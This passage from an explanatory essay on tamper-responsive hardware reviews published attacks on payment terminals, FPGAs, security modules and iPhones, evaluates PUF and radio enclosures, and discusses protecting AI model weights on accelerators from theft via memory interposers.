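Both had tamper protection. The Ingenico had a switch that detected the opening of its case, a sensor mesh across its circuit board, and contacts that detected removal of the keypad panel. Each contact was surrounded by a conductive ring, apparently to stop an attacker from defeating the contact with a conductive liquid. The main processor was in a block of potting with its own mesh. These measures mostly worked as intended and protected the terminal's cryptographic keys fairly well.

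The wire between the terminal and the customer's card was unprotected. During a payment, the card sends its details along this wire and the terminal sends back the PIN for the card to check. British banks had chosen cheaper cards that couldn't decrypt a PIN, so the terminal sent it unencrypted. A thief who recorded both messages could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it in cash machines that didn't require a chip.

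The researchers reached the wire in the Ingenico with a bent paperclip, through its compartment for add-on cards. They tapped the Dione with a needle through a small hole in its back. They also tried the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

Visa had approved both terminals. Manufacturers could qualify under its rules in several ways, such as by showing that an attack would cost more than $25,000 per terminal or that planting a PIN-stealing device would take over ten hours. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these criteria, and with some practice they could attach their tap in minutes.

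The designers had assumed that all the valuable secrets were inside the area the sensors guarded. An industry insider told the researchers that each part of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the parts' designers how their work fitted into the security of the whole. The core specifications for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and no short document listed the threats and the defences against them.

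The incentives were also poor. Shops bought terminals from a list the banks had approved, while customers often had to argue that a fraudulent withdrawal wasn't their fault. The researchers' public summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* (2008), says the terminals' tamper protection mostly served the banks' security rather than the cardholders'.

More sensors would not have solved the problem, because an attacker could put a thin circuit in the card slot. The researchers proposed this attack but hadn't built it. Encrypting the PIN would help only if an attacker couldn't turn the encryption off. Eight of the 15 cards they examined had an unsigned list of supported PIN-checking methods, so someone able to alter that list in transit could make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted. Criminals were already tampering with terminals by then. Shell had withdrawn chip-card terminals from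 its British fuel stations in 2006 after a fraud.

### Reading a key by its heat response

Many FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off, so they reload it from a separate flash chip at every start. To keep competitors from copying the design, manufacturers encrypt the configuration and store the key in a small battery-backed SRAM inside the FPGA. The FPGA can erase this key if it detects tampering, but only while it is running.

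In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a 256-bit key from a Xilinx Ultrascale FPGA that was switched off except for the battery supply to its key memory. They moved an infrared laser across the memory from the back of the chip and measured the current the memory drew.

The laser warms one end of a transistor, which creates a tiny voltage, as in a thermocouple. If the transistor is on, this voltage makes a transistor in the other half of the memory cell leak slightly more current; otherwise it has no effect. A stored one and a stored zero switch on opposite transistors, so a map of the current shows a different pattern for each.

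One scan took 72 seconds. The team tested seven keys, five of them random, and its software read every bit correctly. Finding the memory and working out which cell held which bit took about seven hours, but after that the team could extract a key in less than 15 minutes. The equipment cost $300 an hour to rent with an operator, so an attacker would pay about $2,100 for the preparation and about $75 for each key.

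The FPGA's defences were designed for attackers who need the chip to be running. One counts restarts and can erase the key after too many, because some attacks require measuring the chip repeatedly as it starts up. The laser attack needs no restarts. Battery-powered sensors might not have helped either. Silicon light sensors are unlikely to respond to this laser, because its photons have too little energy to free electrons in silicon. Temperature sensors might respond, but the researchers thought they would use too much power to run while the chip was off.

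The need to save battery power probably also made the key easier to read. The key memory's cells were about 3 micrometres across, compared with about 0.3 for ordinary SRAM on a chip of that generation. Lohrke and colleagues think the designers chose large cells for reliability and low leakage, but large cells are easier to distinguish with a laser.

Xilinx customers can store the key in encrypted form, using a second key built into every Ultrascale chip. Someone who reads the memory can't decrypt the design, but can copy the encrypted key and the encrypted configuration to another Ultrascale chip to make a working clone. A design can prevent this by checking a unique serial number, but the customer must then prepare a separate configuration for each device.

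The team also tested a defence that adds random noise to the battery current. With enough noise, they could no longer see the memory, even at full laser power and after averaging five two-minute scans. They estimated that the battery would still last eleven years, not counting the power needed to generate the noise. A more patient attacker might still succeed, because averaging a hundred times as many scans should reduce random noise tenfold. That would take about 17 hours and cost about $5,000 at the same rental price.

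The laser could reach this chip directly because its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. On a 4758, an attacker would first have to get through the mesh and the metal shielding.

### Keys from an unopened 4758

The Cambridge researchers failed to break the 4758's package, but they got its keys by sending it commands. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) describes a family of attacks that use valid commands in an order the designers hadn't expected.

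Their simplest example is an attack on the VISA security module. To set up a key shared with a cash machine, the module generated two key parts for two people to carry there separately. It then combined the parts with an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ, so any string XORed with itself gives all zeros. A programmer could therefore make the module create a key of all zeros by submitting the same part twice. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key under that known key. The programmer could then decrypt the PIN key on an ordinary computer and calculate any customer's PIN.

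The 4758's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), had about 150 commands. It would export a key only after encrypting it under another key, whose value was secret. The attacker therefore needed an export key with a known value. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, found a way to make one:

1. **Create many related keys.** A bank officer who controlled one part of a key could change that part at will. This was enough to turn one unknown key into 16,384 keys that differed from each other in known ways.
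2. **Find any one of them.** The module encrypted the same known data under every key. A separate machine then tried possible keys until it matched one of the results. Because the differences were known, one match revealed the whole set.
3. **Build a stronger key.** Keys for exporting valuable data had two different halves. The software also allowed keys with identical halves, which are as weak as a single half. The researchers found one of these with a second search, and another flaw let them combine halves from related keys into a full-strength export key that they knew.

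The module then exported the PIN key under this export key, and the researchers could decrypt it.

The large set of keys made the search practical. The old DES cipher has 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, and the researchers' $995 circuit board tested 33 million a second, so trying all of them would have taken nearly 70 years. With 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) keys to find, the board would find a match on average once every 2<sup>42</sup> attempts, or about every 37 hours. The team carried out the full attack twice in 2001. Each attack required two searches, which together took 27 hours the first time and 32 the second.

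Clayton and Bond write that they needed only ten minutes with the module. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of University of Cambridge web pages about the attack, gives about twenty minutes, because each of the two batches of keys took nearly ten. The attacker had to be an insider with permission to combine key parts, or steal such a person's password. The web pages estimate that three or four people in a bank might have the necessary access. The researchers worked in a simulated banking environment.

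None of the 4758's sensors could detect this attack, because nothing physical happened to the card. Its tamper response was based on the assumption that the keys were in danger only when someone disturbed the hardware. A separate certificate, NIST's *Certificate #121*, covers the card with its operating system and gives it Level 3 overall and Level 4 for physical security, but even that certificate does not cover the banking software.

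IBM released a corrected version in February 2002. The officer who checked a finished key could no longer change it, and the software blocked the exports the attack had relied on. But customers upgrading for other reasons could switch these corrections off. That month, Arnold (2002) wrote in *Re: Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a reply sent from an IBM address to a security mailing list, that nobody had reported a real attack by this method. This is weak reassurance, because the Cambridge pages warn that the attack would leave no evidence.

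Other manufacturers' modules had similar problems. Anderson's chapter says researchers found code in the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 that let them authorise the export of live keys. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune used a programming error in a Gemalto module to install their own firmware, which could download all its secrets. According to Anderson, Visa sometimes required new commands for new payment features, and these commands introduced weaknesses across many modules at once. Some companies now sell firewalls to protect security modules from harmful commands.

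The group's failure to find a physical attack suggests that getting through the package took more resources than a strong university team had at the time. But the keys still weren't safe, since members of the same group extracted them with a $995 board. Once they had this cheaper method, they also had less reason to keep working on the mesh. And their failure is weak evidence about what attackers could do with today's tools.

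### Restoring the iPhone's memory

An attacker may also be able to let a device respond and then undo the response. The iPhone 5c imposed growing delays after several wrong passcodes, and its owner could set it to delete all data after ten. In February 2016 the FBI said it couldn't unlock one that had belonged to a terrorist suspect. Outside experts suggested copying the phone's flash memory and restoring the copy after every few guesses. FBI Director James Comey said this didn't work, and the agency got into the phone another way.

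That September, Skorobogatov (2016) showed in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* that copying did work. He removed the flash chip from a phone of the same model, reconnected it so that he could unplug it, and backed it up. He then entered six wrong passcodes, the most he could try before the phone imposed a one-minute wait. After he restored the flash from the backup, the phone allowed another six.

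Each round took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take around 40 hours. He later made complete copies of the chip, which an attacker could swap in while restoring others. This cut each round to 45 seconds:

| Passcode | Rounds of six guesses | Longest time at 45 seconds a round |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 1,667 | About 21 hours |
| Six digits | 166,667 | About 3 months |

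Searching for a six-digit code would also wear out a single flash chip, which survives only a few thousand rewrites, so the attacker would need many copies of the chip. The parts for the experiment cost less than $100.

The attack worked because the phone kept its count of failed guesses in flash memory that an outsider could return to an earlier state, and the processor had no separate record for checking whether the data was current. Encryption didn't prevent this, because the old data was genuine and the phone could still decrypt it. A digital signature wouldn't have prevented it either, because the old data's signature would still have been valid.

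Skorobogatov's first copies failed because Apple's phone stored some data in hidden areas that it reached through undocumented commands. Once he worked out those commands, his copies functioned normally. He described most of the phone's hardware protections as security through obscurity.

A full backup would presumably also have survived the deletion after ten wrong guesses, although he didn't test this. Copying alone didn't reveal the owner's data, because the phone combined the passcode with a secret built into its processor, so every guess had to go through that phone. If he could have copied that secret too, as anyone can copy all the weights of a downloaded AI model, he could have tested guesses on faster computers without delays.

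### Counters that can't go backwards

To prevent this attack, designers put the count in hardware that nobody can restore to an earlier state. A security chip can keep the counter in its internal memory and lower it only by resetting it after a correct passcode. If an attacker restores an earlier copy of the phone's main flash, the chip still has the true count. The chip should also hold a secret that the phone needs to unlock its data. Otherwise, an attacker could ignore the counter and guess passcodes elsewhere.

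Flash memory is difficult to build on the same piece of silicon as a fast modern processor, so phone makers often use a separate chip for this. iPhones introduced since late 2020 have a secure storage chip that holds the passcode counter and erases a value needed for decryption after too many wrong guesses. With a limit of ten guesses, a thief has a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit passcode, whereas the attack on the iPhone 5c would find it within a day.

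The connection between the two chips also needs protection, because an attacker could record a message reporting no failed guesses and replay it later. Skorobogatov recommended a challenge-response check. The processor sends a new random number each time, and the other chip must use it to calculate its answer, so a recorded answer no longer works.

Another type of counter uses fuses that a chip can blow but not repair. The count can never go backwards, but the chip eventually runs out of fuses, so this counter is better for tracking software versions than daily passcode errors.

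An attacker might still try to change the counter inside its chip, or stop the chip from writing to it, as early smartcard attackers did. Prepaid electricity systems faced this problem long before the iPhone. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) describes machines that sold electricity credit, with a counter that stopped sales once the shop had used up its limit. The counter was in the same tamper-resistant module as the keys for the local electricity meters. If someone tampered with the counter, the module was supposed to erase the keys, and the machine could no longer sell credit.

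## What do false alarms and batteries cost, and can other designs avoid them?

An electricity-credit machine also stops working if its module erases the keys by mistake. Designers can't rule out false alarms, because a module has to respond before anyone knows whether an attack would have succeeded. Smith and Weingart accepted that cold storage or a bungled battery change could wipe a module by accident, because an attacker could otherwise use the same conditions to get in unnoticed.

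### What cold and batteries cost the owner

Vibration, power surges and electrical interference can set off an alarm by accident, but according to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, temperature is the worst problem. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a device that wipes itself when frozen can't reliably travel through normal distribution channels. Even IBM's 4770, which keeps its keys down to −38 °C, could lose them in such a hold. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived; cold or a flat battery could have been the cause. Military equipment has to tolerate −55 °C, so a cold alarm would have to trigger at an even lower temperature.

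IBM could have avoided the shipping problem by sending out blank cards and loading their first secrets at the customer's site. But an attacker could then have altered a card on the way, before it held any secrets to erase. Smith and Weingart chose to load the secrets in the factory and accepted that every card had to stay within its safe temperature range from then on. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* reports that such devices typically travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

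After delivery, the owner has to look after the battery. If it runs down, the keys disappear, and nobody can be sure that the package stayed intact in the meantime. One HP Atalla module has ten batteries, two on its main board and eight on an expansion card.

The battery also limits the sensors. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the low power available from a battery conflicts with the need for sensitive measurements. Immler and colleagues built a circuit that measures a mesh very precisely, but it draws about 175 milliamps. At that rate it would empty a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery in less than six hours, whereas a coprocessor's battery has to last for years.

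### Missed attacks and false alarms

Sensor readings vary even when nothing is wrong, so the designer has to decide how large a change counts as an attack. A low threshold catches more attacks but also wipes more devices that nobody has attacked.

Because a device checks its sensors often, even very rare errors matter. Suppose it takes four readings a second, or about 126 million a year. If one reading in a million crosses the threshold by chance, the device will wipe itself about every three days. At one in a billion, it would last eight years on average, but a bank with 100 of them would still lose about 13 a year. The designer can reduce these chance alarms by requiring several abnormal readings in a row, but this increases *D*, the time it takes to detect an attack. It also doesn't help in a cold aircraft hold, where the temperature readings are correct but nobody is attacking the device.

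The best threshold for triggering erasure depends on how much harm each mistake does. A missed attack can reveal the key, while a false alarm destroys it and perhaps the hardware too. Owners could accept more false alarms if they could easily repair a wiped device or restore its keys, but both remedies give attackers new opportunities.

### Why IBM did not offer to revive wiped cards

A card that has wiped itself in the cold may have nothing else wrong with it. IBM wanted to save hardware where possible, so Smith and Weingart looked for a way to revive such cards. But they were difficult to tell from cards that an attacker had opened, modified and resealed. An attacker might replace the flash chips with ones containing malicious software and send the card in for revival. If IBM gave the modified card new keys, it would pass as genuine.

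Smith and Weingart called the problem of proving that a wiped card is genuine "basically unsolvable". The wipe destroys the private key that would prove it, and an attacker who takes a card apart can examine and copy everything else. Inspecting the package isn't reliable either, since a skilled attacker could reseal it convincingly.

They did design a compromise. Each card also held a revival secret that survived a wipe. A trusted authority could use this secret to recognise the card, but an attacker could dismantle a card, extract the secret and build a fake. The revival procedure therefore left the card without proof that it was genuine, and the card needed a new certificate, which could warn others that it had been revived. The product's support team considered the risk of a mistake and decided not to offer the option.

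### Backup keys become the target

An owner who can't revive a card can replace it, but the new card needs the old keys. A bank that lost its only copy of a PIN key could no longer check its customers' PINs, so it keeps a backup. Unless that backup is in another secure module, it has no sensors to detect a thief and trigger its erasure.

Anderson's chapter describes how banks kept the master keys for early modules on memory chips that staff plugged in at startup, or on paper as numbers to type in. A thief could take a chip home and read it, or copy down the numbers. Banks then divided each master key into two or three parts and kept the parts in different safes, under different departments.

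The key custodians were supposed to erase the keys before a repair and re-enter their parts of the keys afterwards. But many senior managers thought using a keyboard was beneath them, and often gave all the parts to the engineer. One dishonest engineer got them to type the keys into a laptop that recorded what they entered. Anderson also found paper master keys for a cash machine in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could look them up.

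Each false alarm adds to this risk, because the custodians have to take the key parts out of their safes and enter them again. A more sensitive alarm can therefore expose the backup even as it protects the copy in the module. Keeping the backup in a second module avoids this, but one accident could wipe both modules if they are in the same building.

### Wiping a device on purpose

An enemy can stop a service without the key, because chilling a module or drilling into it will make it erase itself. More sensitive sensors make this easier. An insider who could never get through a 4758's mesh undetected could still destroy its keys. The same attack on a 4770 would also permanently damage the card.

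*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) states that an attacker gains no advantage by jamming its radio-based alarm, because jamming triggers the wipe. That is true if the attacker wants the data, but an attacker who wants to disable a server would succeed. A deliberate wipe could also help someone steal a key. An engineer like the one in Anderson's account could trigger the wipe, then use a laptop to record the keys when the bank enters them again.

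A bank that keeps its modules in locked rooms, with spares at another site, can tolerate a deliberate wipe better than someone who depends on a single device.

### A package that produces the key

An enclosure with a physical unclonable function (PUF) needs no battery, because the device doesn't have to keep a key in memory while it is off. A PUF is a physical feature that varies from one item to the next in ways that even the manufacturer can't reproduce. In this design, the feature is a set of tiny random differences in the package, and the device works out the key from them each time it starts. Drilling through the package changes the feature and so destroys the key. Freezing the memory or disabling the alarm while the device is off doesn't help an attacker, because the memory holds no key.

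Immler and colleagues made such a package from ordinary flexible circuit board, with one cover for the top of the device and one for the bottom. The top cover contains two layers of 16 conducting tracks each. Every track in one layer crosses every track in the other many times, and the crossings can store a small electric charge. Their capacitance, the amount they can store, is about 50 picofarads for each of the 256 pairs of tracks. Irregularities in the metal make the capacitance vary slightly, and the random part that the device uses is at most about 0.13 picofarads, or a quarter of one per cent of the total.

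To measure something so small, the circuit sends equal and opposite signals down two neighbouring tracks and records what reaches a track in the other layer. The signals would cancel if the two capacitances were identical, so any remaining signal shows the difference between them. A scan of the whole cover gives 128 values in about 38 milliseconds. At startup, the device averages ten scans to reduce noise.

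The device then subtracts the average of each group of values, which removes most of the effect of temperature, and rounds each value to one of 40 levels, or symbols. At room temperature, at most 0.1% of the symbols come out wrong. But each start uses 128 symbols, so up to one start in eight would fail if the device didn't correct errors.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works. During enrolment in the factory, the device chooses a random secret and adds redundancy to it with an error-correcting code. It combines the result with the cover's symbols and stores only the combination, known as helper data. At each later start, it measures the cover again, uses the helper data to recover a slightly damaged version of the coded secret, and corrects the errors. The recovered secret is the key that decrypts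 the device's other keys.

In a toy version, the cover reads as three numbers from 0 to 7, and the code repeats the secret three times. If the secret is 5 and the cover reads 2, 7, 4, the device stores 3, 6, 1. Adding these to the reading gives 5, 5, 5 when counting starts again at 0 after 7.

| When | Cover reads | After adding 3, 6, 1 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the factory | 2, 7, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
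| On a warm day | 2, 7, 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 5, by majority |
| After drilling | 6, 1, 4 | 1, 7, 5 | Lost |

Someone who steals the stored numbers learns nothing about the secret, because each of the eight possible secrets fits some possible reading of the cover.

### What a drill does to the key

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several. The tracks and the gaps between them are each 0.1 millimetres wide, so a 0.3-millimetre hole always cuts at least one track in each layer. A hole that size changes at least 23 of the 128 values, which would leave an attacker with about 80 bits to guess. Drilling changed 47 values in one cover and all but one in another. A 0.2-millimetre hole still breaks at least one track, but a 0.1-millimetre hole may miss them all.

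The team also repaired some of the damage, as a skilled attacker would. The times in this table assume the 10,000 fast computers that Skorobogatov imagined. The last row uses the team's estimate of 3.46 bits per value.

| Hole | Repaired | Values changed | Left to guess | Time to try every possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | No | At least 23 | 80 bits | About 3,800 years |
| 5 mm | Yes | 18 | 62 bits | About 5 days |
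| 0.3 mm | Yes | 8 | 28 bits | Less than a second |

A real attacker would find this harder than these figures suggest. For the 5-millimetre hole, the team reconnected the inner tracks before fitting the cover, and removed the packaging of the chip underneath in advance. An attacker would also have to read all the undamaged values from inside the device. Both repaired holes changed the total capacitance enough to set off a separate alarm, but that alarm works only if the attacker hasn't disabled its circuit. The key's dependence on the package was supposed to make such an alarm less important.

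The team couldn't test patching a hole with a piece of another cover, because its laser couldn't cut the material. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but revealed nothing useful about the key. The researchers aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of the US standard, and they acknowledge that IBM-style materials would make repairs harder.

### Telling heat from a hole

Ordinary error correction fixes errors regardless of their cause. It must fix enough of them that the device doesn't lose its key on a hot day, but not so many that it repairs an attacker's damage. In tests on three covers between −20 °C and 60 °C, Immler and colleagues typically found no more than three to five wrong symbols. If the code can correct five, an attacker who had drilled and repaired the small hole would need to guess only three of the eight damaged values, provided that the temperature caused no additional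 errors. The team points out that an attacker would therefore work at the temperature at which the factory enrolled the device.

Rounding more coarsely lets the device tolerate more heat but also hides small damage. Immler and colleagues divided a scale from −10,000 to 10,000 into 40 levels, each about 500 units wide. They considered this enough because temperature had moved a representative group of values by less than 130 units. But Garb and colleagues analysed measurements from the same project and found that at 60 °C most values moved by up to 700 units, and some by up to 1,500. Changes that large would push many values to a different level, so the original claim to have dealt fully with temperature looks too optimistic.

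Garb and colleagues used the fact that heat and drilling cause different patterns of errors. A hole scrambles whole groups of values, while heat has a milder effect across the cover. They simulated both and designed a code that hides the secret in the parts that survive heat but not drilling. The code puts random filler in the parts an attacker could still read after drilling.

The simulated device had a 306-bit secret, and an attacker who drilled a hole of 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres would still have had to guess about 100 bits. At 20 °C, the device failed to recover its secret in one to four starts per million, depending on the decoding method. Designing for this reliability reduced the security, since the attacker would have had to guess 163 bits if the designers had accepted an error rate of one in 20 for each symbol instead of one in a million.

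The design works only between 5 °C and 35 °C, which is enough for a computer room but not for a car or an aircraft hold. It also doesn't cover smaller holes, such as the ones a few hundredths of a millimetre wide that a laser can make. Garb and colleagues rely on a thick casing to keep probes from reaching the electronics through such a hole.

Removing the battery doesn't eliminate false alarms, because a failure to recover the secret triggers zeroization in this design. If 10,000 devices restarted once a day, between about 4 and 15 would wipe themselves each year without an attack.

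The manufacturer or owner can sometimes enrol a device again, for example after transport has changed its readings. Garb, Obermaier and Ferres included re-enrolment in FORTRESS, their design for a complete security module. Re-enrolment has the same problem as IBM's revival, because someone has to be sure that the cover is intact before the device accepts a new reading as normal.

### Radio waves and a spinning mesh

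Staat and colleagues wanted to protect whole servers, which are difficult to enclose in a fine mesh. They put two antennas inside the metal case and recorded how radio signals travelled between them. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the signal and triggers erasure. In an empty metal box, they could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside.

A working server was harder to protect because its fans and changing temperature also affected the radio signal. The researchers recorded the signal during normal use and ignored the 30% of frequencies that varied most. Over the next ten days, a robot repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the case at 117 positions. With the threshold set high enough to avoid any false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected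 it at 90 to 108.

These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate how well the detection works. The team set the threshold and tested it on the same readings, so another server might produce false alarms at that setting. It also left out about 50 positions, nearly all because the antennas covered them poorly. An attacker could work in such an area or close to the case wall, where the signal is weak. The researchers suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect, but they didn't test one.

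The radio system still needs a battery, because an attacker could open the case during any gap in monitoring. *Enclosure-PUF*, an earlier talk at the 35th Chaos Communication Congress, demonstrated a radio method that protected a secret without an alarm or an erasing circuit. Staat and colleagues agree that a key could in principle come from the radio signal, but someone would first have to show that the signal contains enough randomness.

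*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2021) proposes an inertial HSM, in which a coarse mesh spins around the electronics. To bridge one of the mesh's tracks, an attacker would have to stop the mesh or rotate the tools with it. An accelerometer on the mesh detects any attempt to stop it. At 500 revolutions a minute, a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis measures about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the speed would cut this to about seven times, so the alarm threshold could be set far from normal readings.

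*Can't Touch This* describes a prototype built with ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer designed for cars, and concludes that this combination already gives a useful level of security. The evidence for that is limited, because the prototype was used to test the accelerometer and the transfer of power and data to the spinning part, but in that configuration it lacked the vertical pieces of mesh that would close the sides.

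In their slides, Götte and Scheuermann compare the motor to a computer fan or hard disk and say wear and power use are not a problem. Their claim is reasonable in a data centre, but the mesh would have to keep spinning during shipping, storage and power cuts to protect any keys already inside.

### Keys already in use

A PUF enclosure protects a device best when the device is off. Once the device starts, its key and decrypted data are in working memory, and, like a battery-powered module, it has to detect an attack and erase them before the attacker can read them. The device built by Immler and colleagues therefore keeps checking its cover for broken tracks and for values that change too much or too quickly. A full scan takes at least 38 milliseconds, although the check for broken tracks is faster. The device also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing if the attacker cuts the power,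 and it has to deal with data that lingers in memory. Immler and colleagues leave both problems to other parts of the system. A sudden voltage drop might freeze erasing logic that needs a clock, so the memory may also need asynchronous resets.

The radio system is slower. Each reading took about 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, though Staat and colleagues expect that better engineering could shorten these times.

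With a PUF enclosure, a radio alarm or a spinning mesh, the device's software can still use the key. An attacker could therefore extract the key with a series of valid commands, without disturbing the package, as the Cambridge researchers did with the 4758.

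## Could tamper-responsive hardware protect model weights on AI chips?

A developer that keeps its weights private could store them encrypted and decrypt them only inside protected hardware, much as the 4758 does with its applications' data. Large models run on AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection would have to surround those chips. Weights are harder to guard than a key because they are much larger and because the accelerator needs them unencrypted the whole time it is running the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than four billion times as much as a 256-bit key.

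### Where the weights are in plaintext

An encrypted model passes through several kinds of memory on its way from the disk to the calculation:

| Place | Form of the weights |
|---|---|
| Disk or network storage | Ciphertext |
| Main memory of the host computer | Plaintext, unless the host's processor encrypts its memory |
| The accelerator's own memory | Plaintext, unless the accelerator encrypts it |
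| The accelerator's caches and registers | Plaintext |

The host computer needs the key to decrypt the model. The developer can keep the key on a separate server that releases it only after attestation, in which the host's processor signs a report on the host's hardware and software. The host can then load the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the computer's operator shouldn't be able to read it. Cloud companies sell this arrangement as confidential computing.

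From there the weights go to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor. They stay there for as long as the model is in service, which could be months.

An attacker who controlled the software could copy the weights without opening anything or setting off a sensor, much as the Cambridge researchers took keys from an unopened 4758. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a network card can read an accelerator's memory directly, and that Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles up to 100 gigabytes a second. At that speed, all 140 gigabytes of weights could leave the machine in 1.4 seconds. Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks such access by other companies' devices. Petrie and Aarne propose a stricter arrangement in which all data entering or leaving the accelerator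 passes through an "interlock", a single component inside the protected package that can monitor the traffic and encrypt whatever goes out.

### Erasing 140 gigabytes

Nvidia's H100 accelerator can write to its memory at up to 3.35 terabytes a second. At that rate, overwriting the example model would take

140 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 42 milliseconds

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least two H100s, and each could overwrite its half in 21 milliseconds. The newer B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second. It could overwrite the model in 17.5 milliseconds, or its entire memory in 22.5. These are best-case times because they assume peak speed throughout.

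A card like IBM's 4770 could clear the model's key in less than a millisecond, but that would protect only the encrypted copy on the disk. The accelerator has already decrypted its own copy, which can be read without the key, so the tamper response has to deal with the accelerator's memory as well.

Overwriting that memory in about 20 milliseconds would be fast enough against someone with a drill, but an attacker may still cut the power before the last write finishes. A B200 uses up to 1,200 watts, so it would need at most 27 joules to run for 22.5 milliseconds. A capacitor of about 0.4 farads charged to 12 volts stores that much, but a real design would need a larger one because the chip can't use the last of the charge. This looks feasible for a server, though the capacitor, the memory controller and the alarm would all have to survive the attack.

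The device could also cut the power and let the data in DRAM fade, which might take seconds, or longer if the attacker had chilled the memory. HBM is much harder to move to another machine than an ordinary memory module, so the attacker would probably have to restart the accelerator with different software to read what remained. Hardware that clears the memory before any software can run would prevent this.

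A third option is for the accelerator to encrypt its memory under a key that never leaves the processor. Erasing that short key would make the weights in memory unreadable too, except for any in the caches and registers. How well this works depends on the encryption.

A model's large size helps protect it against slow physical readout. The infrared laser that read a 256-bit key from an FPGA took 72 seconds per scan, and at the same rate it would need about 10,000 years to read 140 gigabytes. A thief would do better to steal a short secret or make the machine copy out its own memory.

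### Breaking encrypted memory for less than $1,000

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that servers use for confidential computing. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, where it can monitor or alter the traffic.

| Attack | Server memory | Result | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel's SGX; also broke AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
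| WireTap | DDR4 | Extracted an SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel servers and signing keys from an AMD one | Under $1,000 |

Intel's SGX and newer TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP, are TEEs. The Battering RAM price comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. Their interposer behaves normally until someone flips a switch, then silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap only observes memory traffic, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer was built from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting a key took under 45 minutes.

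Nobody recovered the encryption key, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit this weakness.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* how an observer can turn repeated ciphertexts into a key. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret, single-use random number and works through it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a table it has just written to memory. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry as the processor writes the table, then watches which ciphertext the processor reads at each step. If the groups were four bits long, the table would have 16 entries, each match would reveal four bits, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who has a signature and its random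 number can calculate the private key, so the team needed only one signature to recover an Intel attestation key.

For someone trying to steal a model's weights, the attestation key is the most valuable thing in the host's memory. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports that an unprotected machine was a genuine TEE. They ran GPU workloads without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, partly by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own. A key server that relied on such reports would send the model's key to the attacker's machine. The attacker would never have to open a protected accelerator, so its sensors would not trigger erasure.

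Earlier work put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000, which made it easier to dismiss such attacks as laboratory exercises. Hobbyists could afford them at the newly reported cost, although an attacker still has to get inside the server.

Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope. Both companies assume that whoever runs the server keeps intruders away from it. That assumption is reasonable for a developer with its own guarded data centre, but many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator.

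A full repair would need new processors, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption with an update. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption varied with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped that variation when it raised the limit to a terabyte for servers, and a terabyte is closer to what a large model needs.

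Some services have started to check that a processor is in a known, secure data centre before they trust its reports. Banks relied on a secure location in the same way when they kept their simpler security modules in locked computer rooms. A tamper-responsive enclosure around the whole server would also help, since nobody could insert an interposer without opening it. The enclosure would have to be in place before an attacker could get to the server, or the interposer might already be inside.

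### Enclosures that erase and enclosures that destroy

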